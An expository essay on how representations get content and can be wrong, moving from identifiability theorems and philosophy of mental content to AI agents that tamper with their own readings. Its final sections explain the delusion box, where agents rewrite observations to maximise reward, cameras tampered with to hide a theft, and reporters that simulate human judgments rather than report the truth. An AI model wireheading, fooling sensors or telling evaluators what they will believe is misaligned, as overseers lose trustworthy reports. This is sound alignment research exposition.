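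The problem depends on T and L having bell-shaped distributions. If they are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, their possible values form a square, and the rotation turns it into a diamond. When P takes its largest value, Q has to be 0, so P and Q are no longer independent and the robot can reject them. Independent component analysis uses this principle for readings that are weighted sums.

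Independence is not enough to recover the variables if the sensors can combine them in any way. One can stretch the evenly spread variables until they are Gaussian, rotate them, and squeeze them back, which gives two variables that are still independent and evenly spread but mix tea and light. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many such solutions exist, and Locatello and colleagues made a similar point in 2019 about neural networks meant to separate the factors behind their data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites both for the conclusion that recovering hidden variables requires further assumptions.

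Hidden variables are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from specified harmless changes. In the usual form, given in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), each learned variable must be a reversible function of exactly one true variable, though the order may differ. The robot may number the lamp first and the tea second, and measure tea in millilitres or spoonfuls, but it may not combine tea and light in one variable. A weaker form allows mixing variables within a group but not between groups.

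A second set of readings can distinguish the two mappings. Suppose the engineer makes the lamp flicker more strongly, so that L has variance 4. T still has variance 1 and remains independent of L. But P and Q now each have variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A robot that assumes its hidden variables are independent in both settings has to reject P and Q. This only works if the sensors combine tea and light in the same way in both settings and the variances of L and T change by different factors. If both variances had doubled, P and Q would have stayed independent.

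Recent theorems extend this idea to hidden variables that cause one another. For readings that are weighted sums of the hidden variables, *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that interventions on these variables and their noise can identify both the variables and their causal links. It also covers the practical case of few settings and limited data. How much one recovers depends on the type of intervention. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when the engineer fixes the lamp's brightness, while a soft one only changes how the variable responds to them. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), hard interventions can identify each variable except for its zero point and scale. With soft interventions on several unknown variables at once, a recovered variable may still be mixed with its direct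 and indirect causes.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) doesn't require readings to be weighted sums of the hidden variables, or interventions on one variable at a time. It assumes that the causal mechanisms change enough between settings and that the function from hidden variables to readings stays fixed. Even then, a recovered variable may remain mixed with some of its direct causes.

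Another approach uses two views of the same scene. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes earlier results based on pairs of observations before and after an unknown, random intervention, with the background noise held constant. If the lamp gets brighter by one unit and nothing else changes, L rises by 1 and T stays the same, while P and Q both rise by 0.71. An account in which only one variable changed therefore has to use L.

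Predictions may not reveal that the assumptions have failed. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) says this about its own method, which uses a second view of the data. Without its assumption about that view, the method can still predict, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the right hidden structure.

Putnam's swap and the 45-degree rotation both leave all the available evidence unchanged, so more evidence of the same kind can't rule them out. The most promising remedies (the causal constraint on reference, Demski's flipped bits and the flickering lamp) all concern what depends on what, not just how well a description fits.

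The two cases differ in whether an experiment can decide between the alternatives. "The hidden variables are T and L" and "the hidden variables are P and Q" are rival hypotheses about the kitchen, stated in words whose meaning nobody disputes, and the engineer can test them by changing the lamp. Putnam's two interpretations belong to a single theory, and every experiment has the same result under both because he also reinterprets "she changed the lamp". Identifiability theorems don't answer Putnam, because they assume that there are definite hidden variables and a fixed function from them to the readings, which is roughly the kind of thing Newman thought we would have to know directly.

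The "permutation" these theorems allow is also much milder than Putnam's. It renumbers the robot's own variables. Once the robot has recovered two of them, it can find out which one represents the tea by watching which one changes when somebody takes a sip.

### Whether different networks converge

Identifiability theorems state conditions under which two learners must arrive at the same hidden variables. Large neural networks seldom come with such guarantees, but they might end up with similar representations anyway. A representation is the long list of numbers into which a network turns a picture or sentence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network has seen only pictures and another only text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*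 (2025) extends this to people. If pictures, text and brain activity all reflect one reality, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures automatically favour large networks. Centred kernel alignment, for example, compares how two networks arrange the whole set of items. When the number of items is limited, representing each item with a longer list of numbers raises the score, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons, any of which could produce a high score by chance.

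To correct for this, they shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the score many times. They subtracted a threshold that scores from shuffled data exceeded at most 5% of the time, then rescaled the result so that a perfect match still scored 1. If the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. To correct the best match between layers, they repeated the whole search on shuffled data.

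Across 204 pairs of a vision network and a language network, compared on 1,024 pictures with text, the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure is how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 1% (10 out of 1,023). This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. More capable language networks tended to agree more with vision networks on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. For instance, both networks might place "teacup" next to "mug" without agreeing on the distance between them.

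Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of convergence can disagree because their criteria differ in strength, and they arrange these criteria in a single ordering. The training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no agreement on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

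Models can also be similar for reasons other than the world they represent. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random settings had a centred kernel alignment of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models haven't learned anything about reality, so the paper attributes much of the similarity to their shared design. A high score alone therefore isn't evidence of a shared picture of the world. This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which is about what happens as models improve.

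Newman showed that it is trivial to say that some relation with a given structure exists. His objection applies less directly to the tests with pictures and captions, because their pairing comes with the data and isn't chosen to make two networks match. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing, the excess similarity disappeared by design. Agreement about neighbours under a fixed pairing is therefore a real finding that could have turned out otherwise.

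It doesn't follow that the networks represent the world correctly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't by themselves determine what they represent, and that the hypothesis risks counting a spurious correlation as representation. If people have labelled photographs of the printed sugar jar "cup", a vision network and a language network trained on those photographs and labels may both place the jar among the cups. Their agreement would then have the same weakness as agreement between two frozen sensors on an aircraft, because a single cause would have made both wrong.

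## Error, and whether a state is about the reading or the world

A network that places the printed sugar jar among the cups has made a mistake only if its internal state is about cups alone. If the state is about cups and things that look like cups, the network is right about the jar. Something has to determine what a state is about, which philosophers call its content, before anyone can call the state true or false.

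Suppose the kitchen robot's image-recognition network enters a state called CUP whenever it scores "cup" at 0.9 or higher. Somebody props a life-size photograph of a cup against the wall, and the network enters CUP. The camera accurately records the light that reaches it, and the network processes the pixels as it always does. The engineer would still say the robot has mistaken a photograph for a cup.

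The simplest causal theory of content can't explain why she is right. If CUP means "whatever triggers CUP", then it also means photographs of cups, and the state is true. When the jar triggers it the next day, it means the jar too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the same problem for a woman who takes a small fox for a cat. On the crude theory, her belief means "a cat or a small fox is present", so anything that would have been an error counts as true. If truth is defined as a "yes" from the look-up, the robot can't be wrong either.

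The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous in the 1980s as the disjunction problem, so called because the theory gives a state an "or" content where we expect a single one. The problem is slightly wider than explaining false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that a question about a dog can make somebody think of dogs without giving them a false belief. Likewise, if the words "Where is the cup?" activated CUP, the robot would not be wrong about anything, but CUP still wouldn't mean that question.

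A second problem is that the cup is only one of the causes of CUP. The cup reflects light, the light forms an image in the camera, and the camera turns the image into pixel values, which trigger CUP. The distality problem is to explain why CUP is about the cup and not the light or the pixels. A state has distal content if it is about the object further out, and proximal content if it is about something nearer, such as the sensor's own condition. If CUP is about the pixels, the photograph doesn't make it false, because the pixels are just as CUP represents them.

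One early answer to the disjunction problem was that only causes under normal conditions determine what a state means. Trees usually grow one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even if a tree missed a ring in a bad summer. The engineer could define normal conditions as good light, a clear view and no photographs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that this answer doesn't exclude the intermediate causes, since an image reaches the camera under normal conditions too. The answer also doesn't explain why CUP should keep the same meaning when conditions aren't normal.

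### Information and function

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, began with information. For him, a state indicates a cup only if there is a cup and, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain that there is one. A state therefore can't indicate something falsely. When the photograph is in view, CUP doesn't indicate a cup. Dretske then proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at "full", so a representation can be wrong.

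In Dretske's earlier work, a state got its function during a training period. A learner practises until the state responds to the right things, and if anything else triggers it afterwards, that is an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word. This is less of a problem for a network, whose developers can record the day they stopped adjusting it. Fodor's other objection does apply to the robot. If the developers had shown the network this photograph on the last day of training, it would have entered CUP, so we might as well say that it had learned "cup or photograph of a cup". The developers could reply that they would have corrected it, but then the content depends on what they intended, and Dretske wanted to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

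Dretske himself raised the distality problem, using the example of marine bacteria that can't tolerate much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down into the oxygen-poor mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. Whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation depends on the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, and the bacteria died because that direction no longer led to the mud. CUP is in the same position, because it indicates cups by indicating cup-like images.

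Adding a second sensor doesn't settle whether CUP is about the cup or the readings, because CUP might then be about "a cup-like image or a reading of 310 grams". In 1986 Dretske proposed requiring that the system be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. A robot that could also learn to recognise cups by their clink, or by how they feel in the gripper, would have no fixed list of readings for CUP to be about. CUP would then be false when the photograph triggered it. Philosophers dispute whether this works, because at any given time the robot has learned only finitely many ways to detect cups, and one could still claim that CUP is about the readings those use. The requirement also seems to exclude innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition.

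### Which causes depend on which

Fodor proposed that a state's content is fixed by the cause on which its other causes depend. Photographs of cups trigger CUP only because cups do. If the developers retrained the network so that cups no longer triggered CUP, photographs of cups would stop triggering it too, but if they retrained it so that only photographs stopped triggering CUP, real cups could still do so. The dependence goes one way, so CUP means "cup", and the photograph triggers it by mistake. Fodor also required the dependence to hold at a single time. Otherwise, a dog that salivates at a bell because it once salivated at food might count as thinking of food when it hears the bell.

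This solves the disjunction problem if we break the link by retraining. But if potters instead started making all cups in the shape of pyramids, the new cups would not trigger CUP, while photographs of old cups still would. The photographs' ability to trigger CUP then doesn't seem to depend on cups' ability to do so.

The same change in design reveals the distality problem, which Fodor himself discussed. Suppose every cup triggers CUP through one type of image. Breaking the link from that image to CUP also breaks the link from cups to CUP, but a change in how cups look can break the link from cups while leaving the link from the image in place. The link from cups therefore depends on the link from the image and not the other way round, so by Fodor's conditions, CUP means the image. If there are many types of image, no single link is basic, and the conditions don't give CUP any meaning. A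 voltage surge that switches CUP on by itself is another difficulty, because its link to CUP doesn't depend on the link from cups.

### What the frog snaps at

Other philosophers look to biology for the function. The usual example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are mostly insects, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet thrown past it. Its visual state is then false if it means "fly" or "food", but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

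Ruth Millikan starts with the system that uses the state. In the frog, that system controls the tongue, and its function is to supply food. In the frog's ancestors, it did this when the state occurred together with food, so the state means that food is present, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. This also deals with the distality problem: the state is about food rather than light or the image in the eye, because neither of those feeds a frog. Similarly, if the robot uses CUP to decide where to pour tea, CUP means that there is a cup, because pouring tea works with a cup but not with a photograph of one.

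Critics say Millikan's account makes contents too specific. An infected fly doesn't nourish the frog either, so perhaps the state means "food that isn't infected". The robot's CUP might likewise mean "a cup without a hole in the bottom". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system would have to be sensitive to signs of infection for its states to mean that.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to raise a different objection. These creatures see something red at the top of a hill and climb towards it every morning because they enjoy the sight. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climb keeps the kimu alive, and natural selection preserves their response to red. On Millikan's account, the kimu's state means roughly "fewer snorf this way", even though they might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts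 this consequence, but Pietroski thinks the kimu are just seeing something red.

Karen Neander agrees with Pietroski. She holds that a visual state represents what the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so its visual state represents something small, dark and moving. To exclude the light and the image from what the state represents, she adds that evolution selected the frog's response to certain light because it was a means of responding to the small, dark thing, and not the reverse.

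On Neander's view, the frog therefore makes no error when it snaps at the pellet, but a frog with certain brain damage does misrepresent when it snaps at an experimenter's hand. Her verdict on the photograph depends on what the network can detect. If the network responds only to outline, colour and shading, CUP is about something with that appearance, so it is true of the photograph. If a second camera lets the network respond to depth, CUP can be about a solid shape, and it is then false of the photograph.

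Neander's condition about means may allow too much. Suppose toads evolved to catch only red insects because red insects are rich in potassium, which toads need. Responding to red is then arguably a means of responding to potassium, so the toads' visual states would be about a chemical they can't see.

Peter Schulte keeps Neander's general approach but requires, among other things, that a constancy mechanism produce the state. Such mechanisms keep perception steady while stimulation varies. For example, a cup looks the same size as we walk towards it, though its image in the eye grows. A robot with shape constancy would combine different views to work out an object's solid shape. Its CUP state would be about that shape, and the flat photograph could trigger it falsely. This gives a more natural reason than Dretske's for treating the cup as the content, but somebody could still claim that CUP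 is about the full set of images that lead to the same result.

Nicholas Shea's account, from 2018, considers what a system reliably achieves. It has three main conditions:

- The system produces an outcome in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but it meets this condition minimally if it also closes them when the light changes.
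- Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised this outcome. Deliberate design can also supply the function.
- Parts of the system have relations to the surroundings that it can exploit, such as a correlation between CUP and cups.

On Shea's account, CUP represents the condition whose correlation with CUP explains the robot's success. The robot gets tea into cups from many angles because CUP usually occurs when a cup is there. CUP also correlates with cup-like images, but this explains the success only indirectly, because an image helps only when there is a cup behind it. So CUP represents a cup, and it is false when the photograph triggers it, as on Millikan's account. Shea's account, like hers, may make contents too specific. Other critics think it counts too many systems as having representations.

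Philosophers haven't settled what the frog represents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts and reports a consensus that none is convincing. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that neither the informational nor the biological theories yield contents as precise as those we usually attribute to people. Some philosophers answer that a frog's state may not have a precise content. That seems plausible for frogs, but it is less satisfactory for a robot, whose owner may want to know whether the robot was wrong about the cup.

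### Where a trained network gets a function

The robot's network came from training rather than evolution, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of artificial selection. During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. On this view, the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss, much as the function of a heart is what natural selection preserved hearts for doing.

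This analogy causes a problem in the robot's case. Reducing the loss meant entering CUP for photographs that people had labelled "cup", so when the robot's camera is pointed at the photograph on the wall, CUP seems to be doing exactly what training selected it for. The sugar jar is a bigger problem, because if its picture had the label "cup" in the training data, a network that rejected the jar would have had a higher loss.

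One solution is to say that the pictures and labels had a function too. People collected them so that the network would recognise cups, so a wrong label is a mistake by their standard. Another solution is to base the function on the network's present use, since the engineer wants to know how CUP helps the robot serve tea, whatever happened in training. Either choice makes CUP false for the photograph, but both rely on people's purposes. This is a problem for a theory of how minds get their content without an interpreter. It would be odd to raise the same objection to an account of a tea-serving robot, since people also gave it a camera and gripper for their own purposes.

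A robot that keeps learning while it works could get a function in a third way. If a failed attempt to pour tea changes its weights, the feedback comes from cups and spills instead of labels. Shea's answer to a thought experiment by Donald Davidson supports this. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no history, so on standard biological theories its brain states aren't about anything. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that the copy's states have no content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once the copy starts learning from its successes and failures.

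Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that even some networks trained on text can meet the usual conditions for content. The people who wrote the text had causal connections to the world, and later training on human feedback can help supply a suitable history. They compare this to the way most people can think about enriched uranium although they know of it only from others.

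An engineer can also examine what a network does with a state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that carries out a simple computation on nearly all its inputs. A state gets its content from its role in that computation. If the network treats two different inputs as the same, it misrepresents them, and this may help explain why it gives the wrong answer. In the kitchen, the engineer could switch CUP on artificially and see whether the robot reaches for the teapot. That would show how the robot uses CUP, but she would still need to know which outcomes count as success.

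### Armstrong's criterion

Stuart Armstrong, whose treatment of "gavagai" relied on counting, uses prediction instead of functions. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he proposes that a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x outside it, in a given set of environments, if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well in those environments. One can measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

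Suppose a cup is in view half the time, and CUP is on exactly when the cup is in view. Knowing the state then removes all uncertainty about whether the cup is there, which is 1 bit. Now suppose the photograph, which also turns CUP on, is in view for half of the remaining time. CUP is on 75% of the time, but a cup is there for only two thirds of that time, and the mutual information between CUP and the cup falls to about 0.31 bits. The mutual information between CUP and a cup-like image is about 0.81 bits, which is all the uncertainty there is about whether such an image is present.

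In the kitchen without photographs, CUP therefore symbolizes cups and cup-like images equally well. Armstrong's own example is a network trained to separate black cats from white dogs. Its output is a symbol for both "cat" and "black". As with "gavagai", he treats the two as synonyms until somebody shows the network a white cat or a black dog.

He applied the criterion to a dispute about thermostats. In 1979, McCarthy argued that one could legitimately ascribe a few simple beliefs to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold. People can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought such simple cases would help them understand more complicated machines. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats is wrong.

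Armstrong argues that the thermostat's internal variable predicts temperature only in a narrow range of environments. If the thermometer stands in the sun, the variable no longer matches the room's temperature. If somebody connects the thermostat to a different wire, the variable doesn't match the room at all, but it still follows the current in the wire. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat measures current more than temperature. This is a useful account of what thermostats get wrong, but it doesn't really answer Searle, who would still have denied that a thermostat with better thermometers has beliefs.

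Armstrong later preferred the example of a greenhouse where the external variable is whether a person is inside:

| Detector | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| An alarm on the door | An intruder climbs through a window, or the wind opens the door |
| A heat-sensing camera | Someone paints over the lens, or a bear walks in |
| A guard who looks in now and then | An intruder disguises himself as a table |
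| A resourceful person with time, money and extra alarms | A very clever adversary arranges a deception |
| A superintelligent robot | Only in extremely contrived environments |

Each detector generally works in a wider range of environments than the one above it, though there are exceptions. The camera might detect the man disguised as a table. The door alarm is a better symbol for a broken circuit than for an intruder, while the resourceful person's belief is a very good symbol for an intruder. Armstrong thinks no computable agent could be right in every possible environment, so he treats grounding as a matter of degree. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), he suggests asking what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether they are well grounded.

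The verdict on the door alarm follows from a general result called the data processing inequality. If a cup affects CUP only through the camera's image, CUP can't carry more information about the cup than about the image. So with one camera, Armstrong's criterion can never favour the cup over a full description of the image, which is the distality problem in numerical form. With several sensors, CUP can carry more information about the cup than about any one reading, but still not more than about all the readings together. A preference for simple descriptions would help, because "cup" is much shorter than a list of every combination of readings that a cup can produce.

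Readers of Armstrong's proposal objected that it starts with variables somebody has already chosen. His criterion tests whether CUP predicts cups, but someone first has to choose CUP from everything in the network and "cup" from everything in the kitchen. Armstrong accepts that correlation isn't enough to make these choices. For example, one could list all the states of a nearby waterfall that happen to occur while CUP is on, and CUP would match that list perfectly. He therefore wants the external variable to be simple and to make sense without reference to the agent.

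Choosing the internal variable by correlation also fails. A superintelligence with access to all of a person's sensory input could estimate the temperature far more accurately than the person feels it, but that estimate would not be the person's belief. For a program, Armstrong suggests starting with the variables named in its code. This would work for a hand-written rule, but a trained network's internal states usually have no names.

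### Being wrong with accurate readings

If CUP is about the pixels, it can be false only when something goes wrong after the camera, as when a voltage surge switches it on in a dark kitchen. To be wrong about the photograph while every reading is accurate, the robot needs a state with distal content. Millikan's and Shea's accounts give CUP distal content most directly, because the robot's success at serving tea depends on cups. Dretske's later account does so only if the robot can keep learning new ways to detect cups, and Neander's and Schulte's only if the robot perceives solid shapes. Fodor's does so only if it can explain why CUP doesn't mean the image. Armstrong's criterion allows the error once somebody has chosen "cup" as the variable to predict, but it doesn't determine which variable to choose.

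Unlike Bickhard's account, none of these requires the robot to be able to detect its error. They also allow two machines with identical networks and identical readings to differ in whether they are right. Suppose a museum uses a copy of the robot's network to find pictures of cups in its archive. When the same photograph triggers CUP there, Millikan and Shea could count the state as true, because the museum's system uses it to find such pictures, even though the same state with the same pixels is false in the kitchen.

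## Systems that can alter their own readings

Suppose the kitchen robot props a photograph of a cup in front of its own camera and rests its gripper on the weight pad until the pad shows 310 grams. The engineer's rule then returns "yes" for On(cup, table). If being true means getting a "yes", the robot has made the sentence true with less effort than it would take to fetch a cup.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes two ways a reading can change. In a mechanistic anomaly, something replaces the process that produces a state, so whatever depends on that state can change too. In a measurement anomaly, only the readout changes. If somebody takes the cup off the pad, the reading falls to zero, and tea poured there lands on the table. If somebody overwrites the reading with a zero instead, the tea would still land in the cup. The definition assumes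 that nothing else depends on the readout, which isn't quite right for a robot that won't pour when it reads zero. But a look-up that defines truth returns the same result in both cases, because the reading is zero in both.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also a program for a "delusion box". The box takes each observation coming from the world, applies the program to it, and passes the result to the agent. At first, the program leaves everything unchanged. The agents are idealised reasoners that consider every computable environment consistent with their history. They differ mainly in what they value:

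| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

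The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it starts using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% for r = 0.5. The agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it can still see the kitchen.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal in the world takes 10 steps, but the box can display the required observations in 3, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3 − 10) = 1/128.

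The prediction-seeking agent gets full value for any correct prediction, however trivial. It makes errors while learning how a complicated environment behaves. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so an environment with a prior probability of one in a million takes about 20 errors to learn. If environments with a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 1/8, the agent needs only about three errors to become confident that there is a box. It can then program the box to show an endless row of zeros and never make another error.

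The kitchen robot could achieve much the same by covering its camera and predicting black. This is a difficulty for the view that truth is the successful prediction of readings, since the robot's predictions would all be correct. Its predictions about what an uncovered camera would show could still be wrong, but a robot designed only to maximize its score would gain nothing by testing them.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations it didn't expect. The box shows only what the agent has programmed, so using it constantly would stop the agent from learning about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They call their results statements with arguments, not theorems. People may not want such an agent for household tasks, because it might learn more from dropping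 cups than from serving tea.

### A false position that fits every reading

An agent can also have a false picture because another agent controls its readings. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) describes a robot, the receiver, that works out its position from the strength of signals from three towers. A second agent, the producer, controls how strongly the towers transmit.

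Their definitions use two models. The receiver's intrinsic model specifies which states the receiver considers possible, how its actions change them, and what readings each state would produce. The extrinsic model describes the world as it really is, from what they call a "third-person or godlike perspective". A correspondence relation links the states of one model to those of the other. The receiver's internal state is plausible if some state in the intrinsic model fits it. A plausible internal state is an illusion if it doesn't correspond to the actual state of the world.

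According to the receiver's model, a tower with strength 100 at distance d produces a reading of 100/(1 + d²), so a reading of 10 means a distance of 3. If the tower's strength drops to 20 but the model still uses 100, the reading at the same spot falls to 2, and the receiver calculates a distance of 7. The receiver draws a circle around each of three towers, with the calculated distance as the radius, and calculates its position as the point where the circles meet. If only one tower changes, the circles usually don't meet at a single point, so no position fits the readings. If all three change in a coordinated way, the circles can meet at the wrong point. The receiver may then stop in the wrong place because its calculated position matches its goal.

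In the simplest version, the receiver calculates its position from the current readings alone. It would be harder to mislead if it also compared changes in its calculated position with its own movements. But if the false position is always two metres north of the true one, this comparison would not detect the error.

Medici and colleagues assume a producer that knows the full state of the world and can set the towers to any strength, and a receiver that has no defences against false signals. Their definition of an illusion depends on the extrinsic model but not on these assumptions. Someone who defines truth as consistency with all the readings has to say that "the receiver is at its goal" is true.

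### Goals about the modelled world

A natural reply is that a robot's goals should be about cups rather than readings. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed this as a remedy for the delusion box. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to maximize that number. Hibbard defined the utility function in terms of a model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions.

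When the kitchen robot compares plans, its model predicts a high camera score whether the robot props up the photograph or fetches a cup, but it predicts a cup on the table only if the robot fetches one. A utility function based on camera scores therefore ranks the two plans equally, whereas one that counts cups ranks fetching the cup higher. In the terms used for mental content, Hibbard replaced a goal that had proximal content with one that had distal content.

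This works if the model correctly represents the photograph as a photograph. It wouldn't help the receiver, whose model doesn't allow for changes in the towers. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, but replies that inaccurate models also cause much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This seems right, and his proposal also gives a robot that wants a cup on the table a reason to correct a false model. If the robot wanted a high camera score instead, it might have a reason to keep the photograph where it is.

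Someone still has to identify which part of the model represents the cup, which is hard if the model is a trained network whose states are unnamed. Hibbard suggested starting with specifications that would match objects in the learned model. Doing this reliably is a large part of the next problem.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI contains a predictor, which uses the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond.

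If the predictor correctly forecasts the misleading video, its internal state probably reflects the tampering, because the tampering produces the video. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report such facts. An obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers hard questions correctly.

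The result could be either of two quite different reporters, a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports which of these places they are in. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

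| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | a diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | an empty pedestal | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it and the camera is misleading | a diamond | "no" | "yes" |

If the training cases are all like the first two rows, both reporters get every answer right, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. If people mislabel some of the cases, the human simulator matches the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes. The human simulator is a kind of sensor look-up that uses a person's judgment as the rule.

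Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that mislead every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors as protection against one's own AI.

Putnam's argument about reference has a practical counterpart here. A reporter in effect assigns an interpretation to the predictor's variables, and several interpretations can make all the training answers true. Unlike Putnam's swapped interpretations, the two reporters' interpretations give different answers about the hidden theft, but the trainers have no correct label for that case.

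### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which show how variables affect each other and which of them an agent observes, chooses or receives as a reward. One diagram represents the real environment, and another represents the agent's beliefs about it.

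An answer to a question about a variable is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, given its model and observations. If the robot thinks the object on the table is a jar with probability 0.7 and a cup with probability 0.3, "jar" is the honest answer, but it is truthful only if the object is a jar. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful.

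Their first result is that, under certain technical assumptions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that observes enough to settle the answer and is capable enough to choose nearly the best policy however the conditions change. Such an agent's model must be accurate enough for its best guesses to be correct.

However, an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. Suppose the engineer judges answers from photographs and mislabels printed sugar jars as "cup" 95% of the time. A robot that recognises the jar earns 0.95 points on average for saying "cup" and 0.05 for saying "jar". Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes such learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, which says what the evaluator will believe. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 5% of cases, the true answer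 still earns more on average.

The impossibility theorem applies when an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then perform equally well in training, so a training strategy that does not favor one capable agent over another may produce either one.

This is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that such a strategy can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. It also assumes indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. If they could inspect the agent's internal states, or show that training favours direct translators, the theorem wouldn't apply. Still, developers who judge a system only by its answers often can't tell which agent training will produce, and perfect feedback on easy questions doesn't change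 that.

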